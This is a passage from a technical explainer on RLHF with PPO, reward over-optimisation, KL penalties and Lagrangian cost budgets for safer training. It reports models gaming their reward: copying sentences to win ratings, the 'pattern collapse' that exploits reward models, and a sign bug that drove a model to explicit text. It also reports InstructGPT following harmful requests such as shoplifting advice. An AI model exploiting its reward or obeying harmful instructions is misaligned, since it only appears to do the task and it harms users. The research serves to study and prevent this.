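The other two tasks were summarising Reddit posts and news articles, with β fixed at 0.03 and 0.1 respectively and 60,000 judgements each. People preferred the model's summaries to ones written by humans for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. These figures overstate how well the model summarised, because it had learned to copy whole sentences, which it did 71% of the time for the posts and 98% of the time for the articles. A simple rule that copies the first three sentences did better than the model on both tasks.

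With copying, 26 of 30 post summaries and 29 of 30 article summaries were accurate, compared with 6 of 30 for the untrained model. But Ziegler and colleagues suspect that the people judging the summaries also used copied text as a quick sign of accuracy, in which case the reward model learned that shortcut from them.

### InstructGPT

Three years later, Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3, at sizes up to 175 billion parameters, and to almost anything customers asked for. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the models' responses, between four and nine per prompt. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs. The reward model learned from each pair by minimising

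$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where y_w is the response the contractor preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ is the function that turns log-odds into probabilities. Under this loss, a response that scores 1 point more than another should win about 73% of comparisons.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and to GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt in 71%. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with only 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3. On tasks that required using only information from a given text, InstructGPT's answers included invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The final training of the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

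PPO also damaged some abilities. Ouyang and colleagues repaired most of the damage by mixing in the original training task, predicting ordinary text from the internet:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+c\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining text}}\big[\log\pi(x)\big]$$

π_SFT is the reference model. They set β to 0.02 and c to 27.8, and called the result PPO-ptx. Unless they say otherwise, "InstructGPT" means this version. For the largest models, when the prompt included a few worked examples, the scores were:

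| Test | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

A stronger KL penalty was not an adequate substitute for the extra term. On the smallest model, Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, with the original GPT-3 as the reference model. Reading comprehension still did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the penalty acts only on responses to the training prompts, while the extra term trains the model directly on ordinary text.

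### Which implementation details mattered?

Published formulas leave out many choices that affect the result. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reports an attempt to reproduce the 2019 experiments from OpenAI's code. The engineers matched the original learning curves on the two book-continuation tasks only after copying small implementation details.

One of these was in Adam, the standard method for turning gradients into parameter changes. The software libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow place a tiny constant in Adam's formula differently, and the PyTorch version takes larger steps early in training. The largest probability ratio in the early updates was 1.81 with PyTorch and 1.23 with the original code, and ratios hit the clipping limit more than four times as often with PyTorch. This hardly affected performance with a small GPT-2, but with the much larger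 GPT-2 XL, the KL divergence from the starting model reached 17.5 in one run, when the target was 6.

The engineers did not reproduce the summarisation results. Training was brittle, and one run cost roughly $3,000 because it took almost four days on hardware rented at about $31 an hour.

Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, tested PPO's implementation details one at a time, mostly on a Chinese-language model with 7 billion parameters. In plain PPO they observed what they call pattern collapse, in which the policy learns patterns that the reward model scores too highly. The reward kept rising and the training loss looked healthy, but human judges and GPT-4 did not find the responses better. Longer responses, growing KL divergence from the reference model, and falling perplexity (higher probabilities for the generated tokens) were better warning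 signs than reward or training loss.

| Detail | What Zheng and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| KL penalty at each token | critical for long, stable training |
| Supervised fine-tuning before PPO | essential; without it the model's command of language broke down |
| Normalising rewards and cutting off extreme ones | steadier training, but collapse could still come later |
| Training the critic before PPO starts | steadier training |
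| Starting the critic from the reward model or the fine-tuned model | similar results in the end |
| Dividing rewards by their running spread | little effect |
| Entropy bonus | very sensitive to its settings, with no clear gain over the KL penalty |

The PPO-max recipe combines the useful choices. On English prompts designed to test harmlessness, people preferred the PPO-max model's answers 62% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 5% of the time; the rest were ties. On ordinary requests for help, the gap was smaller, 44% to 30%.

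Teams have reported different effects from the KL penalty, but they also gave it different weights (β). Zheng and colleagues note that Anthropic found little effect, but Anthropic used a weight of 0.001, while they used 0.05. Ouyang and colleagues got poor human ratings with β at 0 and at 2, and the best ratings at about 0.01 to 0.02. These weights aren't strictly comparable, because each team's reward model has its own scale, and doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving β.

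### Where PPO is used now

PPO's memory needs and fragility encouraged simpler methods. In October 2023, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* still called PPO "the standard algorithm" for fine-tuning language models on human feedback. In his 2026 textbook, Lambert describes it as the algorithm that many early projects after ChatGPT built on, and presents it alongside several alternatives that have no critic. Two of these, RLOO and GRPO, which appeared in the comparison with CFPO above, need memory for one fewer large network. They also avoid training a critic from a language model, a task for which Lambert writes that researchers have not established best practices.

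Critic-free methods are most clearly established in training for reasoning, where a program can check whether the final answer is right. Lambert calls GRPO particularly popular for this kind of training, and DeepSeek used it for its V3 and R1 models. Many reasoning projects also drop the KL penalty, plausibly because an answer check gives the policy less to exploit than a reward model does.

It is less clear which algorithm researchers prefer for RLHF itself. Lambert doesn't name a best one and says that many of the algorithms can be tuned to fit a given task. Çağatan and colleagues used RLOO rather than PPO as the baseline for their 2026 RLHF experiment, which suggests that researchers no longer choose PPO by default. Neither source shows how many companies still train their own chatbots using PPO with a critic.

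GRPO drops PPO's critic but keeps its clipping, which newer methods are now changing. With ε = 0.2, the upper limit is 1.2 times a token's old probability, so a token at 0.01 reaches it at 0.012 and one at 0.8 reaches it at 0.96. Lambert points out that a rare but important token, such as the start of a key reasoning step, can lose its gradient before the model has learned to use it. GSPO addresses this by computing one ratio for the whole response, and CISPO caps the weight on each token's gradient without setting the gradient to zero.

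RLHF normally leaves out discounting, but Lambert expects that it may matter again for agents that search the web or run code, since each of their decisions has its own consequences. For the same reason, a critic that estimates the value of each state separately might be worth using again.

### Reward over-optimisation

The copied summaries and the collapsed patterns are both cases of *reward over-optimisation*, in which raising the reward model's score past some point makes the responses worse by the standard the score was meant to represent. Measuring this with people is expensive because it takes many judgements at every stage of training, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then trained policies against a proxy with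 PPO and tracked the gold score.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, this formula fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants a and b depend on factors such as the size of the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the score peaks at d = e^{a/b−1}, and it returns to its starting level at d = e^{a/b}. The KL divergence at the second point is e², or about 7.4, times the divergence at the first. For example, if the score peaks at a divergence of 20, the formula predicts that it will lose all its improvement by a divergence of about 148.

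Larger proxies and more training data gave higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, although Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner. This result is mildly reassuring, but it comes from only two sizes, both small by current standards.

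Gao and colleagues found that the gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without the KL penalty. The penalty only stopped the policy's drift sooner, much as ending the training early would have done. This is compatible with what Zheng and colleagues found, because a penalty that stops the drift matters a great deal in a long run, even if it does not improve the gold score at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be sensitive to training settings.

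Over-optimisation also occurs in *direct alignment* methods, which train the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model, so replacing PPO with one of them does not remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula describes how often GPT-4 prefers these methods' responses, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

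### Why the KL penalty is not a safety budget

Under a fixed β, the best policy gives each response its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the response's score. If a dangerous answer and a harmless answer to the same prompt have equal scores, their probabilities are therefore multiplied by the same factor. The penalty can help preserve good behaviour the reference model already has, but only until the reward for abandoning that behaviour exceeds the penalty for doing so.

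In an extreme case, a coding error in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment made the program reward the text that people would rate lowest, while the KL penalty continued to favour natural language. The researchers had told people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote only that, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered what they called "maximally bad output" only when training had finished. The reversed reward would probably have produced gibberish without a working KL penalty, which kept the text fluent.

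InstructGPT was trained with a correct reward and a KL penalty throughout, but it still gave practical advice when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store. When researchers told the largest model to be as biased and offensive as possible, an automatic classifier gave its text an average toxicity score of 0.40, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3. This happened because Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness to the user over avoiding harm when they collected the rankings for training, so the reward model gave higher scores to responses that did as the user asked. They describe the models' willingness to follow harmful instructions as perhaps their greatest limitation.

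Real training can change behaviour noticeably with very little drift, though the earlier example of a chatbot becoming far more dangerous was invented. Zheng and colleagues obtained clearly better responses from a policy whose KL divergence from the reference model was almost zero. Setting a KL target instead of a fixed β makes the amount of drift more predictable, but it does not limit harm either.

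## When is a safety budget equivalent to a fixed penalty?

In theory, the Lagrangian matches every safety budget to a weight on cost. Training with that weight doesn't always produce a policy that meets the budget, though, and the KL penalty in RLHF strongly affects whether it does.

### The price of cost

The Lagrangian combines the expected return, the expected cost and the budget in one expression:

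$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of cost. A policy that exceeds the budget by 2 units loses 2λ, and one that stays 2 units below it gains 2λ.

For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy. The policy that maximises the Lagrangian therefore also maximises J_R − λJ_C, which is the fixed-penalty objective. The budget has dropped out: a developer who trains with a weight of 3 solves the same problem whether the intended budget was 0.1 or 0.5. (Rectified penalties, which charge only for cost above the budget, keep d in the objective.)

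The budget matters again once λ can vary. Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then chooses λ to minimise the Lagrangian. If the policy is over budget, the opponent can raise λ without limit, and the value falls to minus infinity. If the policy is within budget, the minimum is J_R, which the opponent reaches at λ = 0, or at any λ when the cost is exactly d. The best policy against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest J_R within the budget.

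The *dual problem* reverses the order: the opponent picks λ first, then the policy is chosen to maximise the Lagrangian at that λ. Choosing the policy second is an advantage, so the dual problem's value is never below the original problem's, and the difference between them is called the duality gap. When the gap is zero and an optimal multiplier λ* exists, the maximum of the Lagrangian at λ* equals the best return within the budget.

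### Why the gap is zero

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that CMDPs have no duality gap, although expected return is not a concave function of the policy. Their proof uses the fact that a single randomised policy can always reproduce the average return and cost of a mixture of policies. For example, the two policies in Bista's exercise have returns of 90 and 70 and costs of 12 and 5. A robot that chooses the first with probability 3/7 on each drive and the second otherwise has an average return of 78.6 and an average cost of exactly 8, which is the budget.

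Because policies can be mixed, the curve of best achievable return against budget never falls below a straight line between two of its points. At any budget above the lowest achievable cost, some straight line therefore touches the curve from above. Its slope, λ*, is the rate at which the best achievable return rises with a small increase in the budget.

The theorem assumes that rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy has a cost strictly below the budget (Slater's condition). A budget of zero fails this condition in Safety Gym because costs there cannot be negative. The theorem also assumes that the policy can be any randomised policy, but a neural network can represent only some of them.

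Paternain and colleagues bounded the duality gap that remains when the policy is a neural network. If the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total error of ε in every state, the gap is at most proportional to ε/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, rewards and costs of at most 1 per step and a multiplier of 3, an ε of 0.001 allows a gap of up to 0.4, while the return could be as high as 100. They caution that common robot policies output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution, so they can't choose at random between hard left and hard right. A language model outputs a separate probability for every token, so it comes closer to meeting the assumption that the network can match any policy.

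An example from Ramirez and colleagues shows why it matters whether a model can choose at random between solutions. The task is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below 0.6. The best single solution has cos x = 0.8. A penalty weight below 1 gives sin x = 1, which breaks the limit, and a weight above 1 gives sin x = 0 and cos x = 1, which stays further below the limit than necessary. The dual value is 0.4, which is 0.4 below the best single solution. Choosing at random between the two extremes, with the right probabilities, would give an average cos x of 0.4 and meet the limit on average, but an ordinary trained model can't do this because it has only one set of parameters.

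The result also depends on having a single, fixed environment. If a policy must meet its budget in the worst of several possible environments, the duality gap can be positive, as a counterexample in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows.

### A chatbot with two responses

Suppose a chatbot can give two responses to a prompt. Response A has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, and response B has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0. The reference model picks each response half the time, and the KL penalty coefficient β is 1. The budget limits expected cost to 0.1, so the chatbot may pick A at most 10% of the time.

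The best policy for a given λ follows from the formula for RLHF with a fixed β, with r − λc in place of the reward:

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y))/\beta}$$

Here A's net reward is 2 − λ and B's is 1, so the policy picks A with probability σ(1 − λ). With no penalty (λ = 0), this probability is 73%. Reducing it to 10% requires λ = 1 + log 9, or about 3.20.

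The duality gap is zero here too. At the budget, the expected reward is 1.1 and the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.368, so the KL-penalised reward is 0.732. The Lagrangian, with the KL penalty included, has the same maximum at λ* = 3.20. Raising the budget from 0.10 to 0.11 raises the maximum KL-penalised reward by about 0.031, or 3.1 per unit of cost, which is close to λ*.

If A's reward rises to 3 while the safety budget and the weight λ = 3.20 stay the same, the chatbot picks A with probability σ(2 − 3.20), or 23%, which is more than twice the budget.

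For two responses like these, the matching weight has an exact formula. If p is the reference model's probability of picking A and Δr is A's reward minus B's, then

$$\lambda^*=\Delta r+\beta\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{d}{1-d}\right]$$

or zero if this is negative, because the budget then has no effect. The budget is only one of four inputs. The table changes the others one at a time and keeps the budget at 0.1:

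| Change to the example | λ that meets the budget | Cost if λ stays at 3.20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.20 | 0.10 |
| A's reward is 3 | 4.20 | 0.23 |
| A's reward is 1 | 2.20 | 0.04 |
| β is 0.1 | 1.22 | almost 0 |
| Reference model picks A 10% of the time | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Reference model picks A 90% of the time | 5.39 | 0.50 |
| Half of all prompts have only harmless responses | 2.39 | 0.05 |

The weight needed to meet the same budget ranges from 1.00 to 5.39. The last column shows errors in both directions, since a weight that is too high keeps the chatbot from using A as often as the budget allows.

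### Can developers calculate the weight before training?

For a robot, the equivalent of Δr is the return that safer and riskier routes would earn. This is usually unknown until the robot has learned to drive them. Paternain and colleagues write that tuning the weights can be as hard as solving the reinforcement learning problem.

RLHF is an exception, at least in principle, because the best policy is a reweighted version of a reference model that already exists. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, used this to calculate λ* before training. For a single cost, λ* minimises

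$$g(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,e^{(r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y))/\beta}\right]+\lambda d$$

Everything in this formula can be estimated from the reference model's own responses. The slope of g at λ is the budget minus the expected cost of the best policy for that λ, so at the minimum the expected cost equals the budget, unless λ* is zero. Huang and colleagues sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a 7-billion-parameter model, scored them with a reward model and a cost model, and solved for λ at eight safety targets. They then trained a model with each λ, using a direct alignment method rather than PPO. The measured improvements in safety were close to the predictions, and the models nearly met their targets.

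Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, made the same calculation but left the language model unchanged. Their program generated several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest r − λc. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the calculated λ was 0.6. With smaller values, the responses exceeded the budget, and with larger ones they met it but were less helpful than necessary. However, when GPT-4o-mini rated the chosen responses, its helpfulness and harmlessness scores hardly changed with λ. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini barely distinguishing between the two qualities, since its ratings of them had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for separate reward and cost models. That explanation is plausible, but it means that the evidence for the benefit of the right λ comes only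 from learned scores.

The calculation becomes less reliable when β is small, because the exponential then gives nearly all the weight to a few of the highest-scoring samples. Chittepu and colleagues prove an error bound that grows exponentially as β shrinks. The formula for the best policy also assumes perfect training. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) points out that with a neural network, the problem is no longer concave in the parameters. Most constrained RLHF methods therefore update λ during training instead.

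### The same example without the KL penalty

Without the KL penalty, A is worth 2 − λ and B is worth 1. The best policy always picks A if λ is below 1 and always picks B if λ is above 1. Its cost jumps from 1 to 0 as λ rises past 1, and no value of λ makes picking A 10% of the time the only best policy.

That mixture is still the best policy within the budget, with an expected reward of 1.1. The Lagrangian's maximum at the optimal multiplier, λ = 1, is also 1.1, so the duality gap is zero. But every policy achieves this maximum, including the one that always picks A, so the multiplier alone does not identify the best policy within the budget.

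The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice's average winnings are zero whatever she does. She should still play at random, because Bob could exploit any other strategy if he were free to change his own. Similarly, always picking A is as good as the mixture only while λ stays at 1.

More generally, an ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that never randomises, whereas a constrained one may need a policy that does. Training with a fixed λ* has the same optimal value as the constrained problem, but the equivalence extends to the policy only when a single policy is best at λ*. *ReLOAD* (2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the idea that training with λ* is enough to solve the constrained problem. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods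 in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) still describes training with a fixed λ* as equivalent to solving the original problem.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a patrolling robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. Choosing at random between its two available moves meets both requirements. With fixed weights below 1 on both regions, the best policy spends half its time at the base and can neglect one region. If one region's weight is above 1 and larger than the other's, the robot stays in that region permanently. If both weights are exactly 1, all policies tie. Continually adjusting the weights makes the robot switch between policies so that it meets the requirements on average,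 but the policy in use at any one moment may break them, so it is unsafe to stop adjusting and keep the latest policy.

The KL penalty removes these ties by making the objective strictly concave in the response probabilities, as *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) notes. Each λ therefore has exactly one best policy. In the two-response example, the jump at λ = 1 becomes a smooth slope that steepens as β falls. With β = 0.02, the value used for InstructGPT, raising λ from 0.956 to 1.044 cuts the probability of picking A from 90% to 10%.

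Robot training normally has no reference model, so ties can occur. Ties matter less if many policies lie between the safest and the most rewarding. For example, a robot that can pass a danger area at any distance may come close to its budget without randomising, but one that must choose between two bridges may not.

### What a fixed penalty needs

A fixed penalty can meet a budget if the best policy changes gradually with λ and developers find the right weight. That weight stays right only while the scales of reward and cost stay the same. If a retrained reward model doubles every score, A's advantage over B in the example rises from 1 to 2, and a weight of 3.20 again gives a cost of 0.23. Dividing rewards by their running spread, one of the PPO details that Zheng and colleagues tested, can change the effective weight on cost during a run unless the program rescales the cost in the same way.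 A new mix of prompts can also make the old weight wrong.

The trial-and-error search for the weight has a clear direction, because the expected cost of the best policy never rises as λ increases. The search is difficult because the weight must be accurate. To keep the cost between 0.09 and 0.11 in the two-response example, λ must lie between 3.09 and 3.31 when β is 1. When β is 0.02, the acceptable range is less than 0.005 wide. Ramirez and colleagues found a similar problem in a classification task whose target was an average predicted probability of 70% for one class. Every weight they tried either missed the target or overshot it and reduced accuracy.

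A weight found for one task is a poor guide to another. Spoor and colleagues trained robots with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight tasks, and the best weight depended heavily on the task. But such a sweep shows the return achieved at each level of cost, so a developer who has already run one can use it to choose weights for several budgets.

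## How does PPO-Lagrangian adjust the penalty during training?

PPO-Lagrangian adjusts the weight on cost while it trains the policy, raising it when the policy exceeds its cost budget and lowering it when the policy stays below. Otherwise, it is ordinary PPO with a second critic.

### The algorithm

Each round has six steps:

1. The current policy acts for a fixed number of steps, and the program records the reward and cost of each one.
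2. The program averages the total cost per trajectory, which estimates J_C.
3. A reward critic and a cost critic supply the predictions for two advantages per action, A_R and A_C, both computed by generalised advantage estimation.
4. The program combines them into a single advantage:

$$A=\frac{A_R-\lambda A_C}{1+\lambda}$$

5. PPO updates the policy with its usual clipped objective, using this combined advantage, and both critics learn from the same batch.
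6. The program updates the multiplier with learning rate η:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d)\big)$$

The maximum stops λ from becoming negative, which would reward the policy for doing harm. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for an open-source safe reinforcement learning library, describes the multiplier update as the last step, but the code it lists runs that update just before the policy update. The order only affects whether a new λ takes effect in the same round or the next.

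Suppose an action has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 1. At λ = 1, its combined advantage is 0.5, so PPO makes the action more likely. At λ = 3, the combined advantage is −0.25, so PPO makes it less likely.

Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the updates to a reasonable size. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain that without it, a large λ can change the policy's parameters so much that learning becomes unstable. Clipping doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't bound the size of a step. With the division, the weights on reward and cost always add up to 1. They are both 0.5 at λ = 1, and 0.01 and 0.99 at λ = 99. The division doesn't change which policy is best for a given λ, because it scales the whole objective by a positive number.

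Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, adjusted the policy's learning rate according to λ. With λ fixed at 1, PPO-Lagrangian trained a simulated car better at a learning rate of 0.0006 than at 0.0003, but with λ fixed at 5, the lower rate was better. One of the two formulas they derived makes the learning rate proportional to 1/(L_R + λL_C), where L_R and L_C measure how quickly the reward and cost gradients change with the policy's parameters. If L_R and L_C are equal, this has the same effect on a plain gradient step as dividing the gradient by 1 + λ.

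*Lagrangian Methods*, from another open-source library, SafePO, gives defaults of 25 for the budget, 0.001 for the initial λ and 0.035 for its learning rate. In the documentation's example the average cost is 50, so the formula above would add 0.035 × (50 − 25) = 0.875 to λ. But SafePO passes the update through Adam, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so the first step is about 0.035 however far the policy is over budget. If the excess stays constant, λ needs about 29 rounds to reach 1.

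### Four updates, and what happens when the policy responds late

The chatbot with two responses picks the harmful one, A, with probability σ(1 − λ) once it has fully adapted to λ. That probability is its cost, and λ = 3.20 brings it to the budget of 0.1. With η = 1, λ starting at 0, and a chatbot that adapts fully before every update, the first four updates are:

| Update | λ before | Cost | Cost minus budget | λ after |
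|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 1.12 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 1.49 |
| 4 | 1.49 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 1.77 |

The cost is then 0.32, still three times the budget. Each update raises λ by less as the cost nears the budget, so λ approaches 3.20 without passing it. The cost first drops below 0.11 after 27 updates.

Real policies take time to learn. Suppose the chatbot's behaviour in each round suits the λ of five rounds earlier:

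| Updates made | λ, immediate response | Cost | λ, late response | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.77 | 0.32 | 2.52 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 2.16 | 0.24 | 3.79 | 0.59 |
| 11 | 2.66 | 0.16 | 4.89 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 2.89 | 0.13 | 4.55 | 0.02 |
| 30 | 3.12 | 0.11 | 3.61 | 0.05 |

With the late response, λ passes 3.20 at the sixth update, while the chatbot still picks A 59% of the time. λ keeps rising until the cost no longer exceeds the budget, and peaks at 4.89. The chatbot later picks A only 2% of the time, a fifth of what the budget allows. λ falls slowly because the cost can't go below zero, which limits the decrease to 0.1 per round, whereas λ can rise by up to 0.9. A tight budget therefore lets λ overshoot much faster than it can recover.

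If λ then falls too far before the policy responds, the cost rises above the budget and the cycle starts again. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) describes this oscillation as alternating between ignoring the constraint and enforcing it more than required.

### Why λ should change more slowly than the policy

The measured cost shows whether λ is right only if the policy has had time to adapt to that value. Convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods therefore usually assume that λ changes much more slowly than the policy.

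*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) introduced an early example, RCPO, which subtracts λ times the cost from the reward at every step and trains one critic on the result. RCPO updates the critic fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest. Stooke and colleagues prefer separate critics for reward and cost because a combined critic becomes outdated whenever λ changes, whereas the outputs of separate critics only need to be reweighted using the new λ.

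Tessler and colleagues proved that RCPO converges to a policy within budget under certain assumptions. The learning rates must shrink towards zero, but slowly enough for training to continue, and λ's rate must become negligible compared with the policy's. Returns must be bounded. The cost must also have no local minimum above the budget, since a policy could get stuck there. If it has one, training still converges, but the final policy may exceed the budget. In that case, λ needs a cap and serves only as a penalty.

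Practical settings often don't meet these conditions. A constant learning rate, such as SafePO's 0.035, never shrinks. Tessler and colleagues started λ's learning rate at 0.0000005 to avoid oscillation in their robot experiments. Their decay factor of 1 − 10⁻⁹ reduces that rate by at most 0.1% over a million steps.

Those experiments used PPO to train six simulated robots whose average motor torque had to stay below 25%, and compared RCPO with fixed penalty weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. RCPO met the limit on three robots and slightly exceeded it on the other three, reaching 26.7% at worst. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the two larger weights cut torque to about 14% but gave a return of about zero, while RCPO reached a return of 1,547 with torque at 26.7%. On Walker2d, however, training with no penalty met the limit and reached a return of 3,364, compared with 592 for RCPO. The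 comparison is also a weak test of fixed penalties because it included no weights between 0.00001 and 0.1, a ten-thousandfold range that might contain a better one.

Chen and colleagues give a bound that includes the policy's incomplete training. After K updates, the best λ tried so far falls short of the optimal value of the dual problem by at most

$$\frac{(\lambda_0-\lambda^*)^2}{2\eta K}+\frac{\eta\,\big(B+(1-\gamma)d\big)^2}{2(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\epsilon_k$$

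where B is the largest cost per step and ε_k measures how far the policy was from the best one for that round's λ. More updates shrink the first term but not the second, which only a smaller η can reduce. With γ = 0.99, B = 1, d = 25 and η = 0.035, the second term is about 273, although no policy can have a discounted return above 100 if rewards are at most 1 per step. The bound is therefore useless at that learning rate. The third term remains for as long as the policy lags behind λ. To reduce it, Chen and colleagues derived their learning rates for the policy by assuming that the objective is bowl-shaped in the policy's parameters, which they acknowledge is generally untrue in reinforcement learning.

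If the multiplier adjusts slowly, the policy may exceed its constraint limit for many rounds before the penalty is large enough to change its behaviour.

### The update as integral control

If we ignore the rule that λ can't be negative, the multiplier equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all past differences between cost and budget. Engineers call this *integral control*. It keeps changing λ until the cost matches the budget, but because it uses past differences, λ can be at its highest just as the cost returns to the budget, as in the late-response example. Stooke and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulated four-legged robot, where λ and cost rose and fell a quarter of a cycle apart.

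They explain the oscillation with an equation for how the policy's parameters θ move during training. If g is the cost minus the budget, then for small, exact gradient steps

$$\ddot\theta+A\,\dot\theta+\eta\,g\,\nabla g=0$$

An equation of the same form describes a weight on a spring with friction. The last term pulls the policy towards its budget, and the matrix A, which depends on the curvature of the reward and cost, acts as the friction. If the friction is too weak, the policy overshoots the budget.

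Adding momentum to the multiplier's updates does not reliably stop it from oscillating. Sohrabi and colleagues tuned a range of popular optimisers for the multipliers of a simple classification problem, and with every one the multipliers oscillated without reaching the right values. Only their own method, which adds a proportional term to the integral one, converged. The optimistic gradient method is a special case of their method, and researchers have since proposed a variant of this special case for language models. Sohrabi and colleagues also considered resetting λ to zero as soon as the constraint is met, but a noisy measurement can trigger the reset by mistake.

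*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes instability as a widely recognised challenge even with a single multiplier, and reports that it worsens when a neural network outputs a different multiplier for each state.

### Proportional and derivative terms

Stooke and colleagues replaced the update with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard tool for regulating machines:

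$$I\leftarrow\max(0,\;I+J_C-d)$$

$$\lambda=\max\Big(0,\;K_P(J_C-d)+K_I\,I+K_D\max(0,\;J_C-J_C^{\text{prev}})\Big)$$

The constants K_P, K_I and K_D are called gains. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary update, with K_I as its learning rate.

The proportional term depends on the current excess cost and is zero when the excess is zero. In the spring equation it changes A to A + K_P∇g∇gᵀ, which adds friction in the direction where the cost changes fastest. The derivative term raises λ when the cost is rising, even if the policy is still within budget, and does nothing when the cost is falling. The integral term is still necessary because λ usually has to be positive when the cost is steady at the budget, and the other two terms are zero there.

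Suppose the budget is 25, K_P is 0.1, and K_I and K_D are both 0.01. The running total I is 100, and the cost rises from 30 to 40. The proportional, integral and derivative terms are 1.5, 1.15 and 0.1, so λ is 2.75. If the cost then falls to 20, the terms become −0.5, 1.1 and 0, and λ drops to 0.6. With the integral term alone, λ would have fallen only from 1.15 to 1.10.

Such quick reactions also make λ sensitive to noise in the measured cost. Stooke and colleagues therefore smoothed the proportional and derivative terms and computed the derivative from costs 15 rounds apart. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), which presents a successor to Safety Gym, warns that a large K_P can itself make λ oscillate and that a large K_D can make it overreact to noise.

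With the ordinary update, PPO overshot its budget or oscillated in most of the Safety Gym environments that Stooke and colleagues tried. On a task where a four-legged robot had to press buttons, adding a proportional term removed the oscillation at budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 while keeping the return high. They then tried a wide range of K_I values on four tasks, with four runs per setting, and added up the cost above the budget over all of training. The proportional term reduced this total on every task when K_I was below 0.1. The derivative term prevented overshoot and slowed the rise of cost towards the budget.

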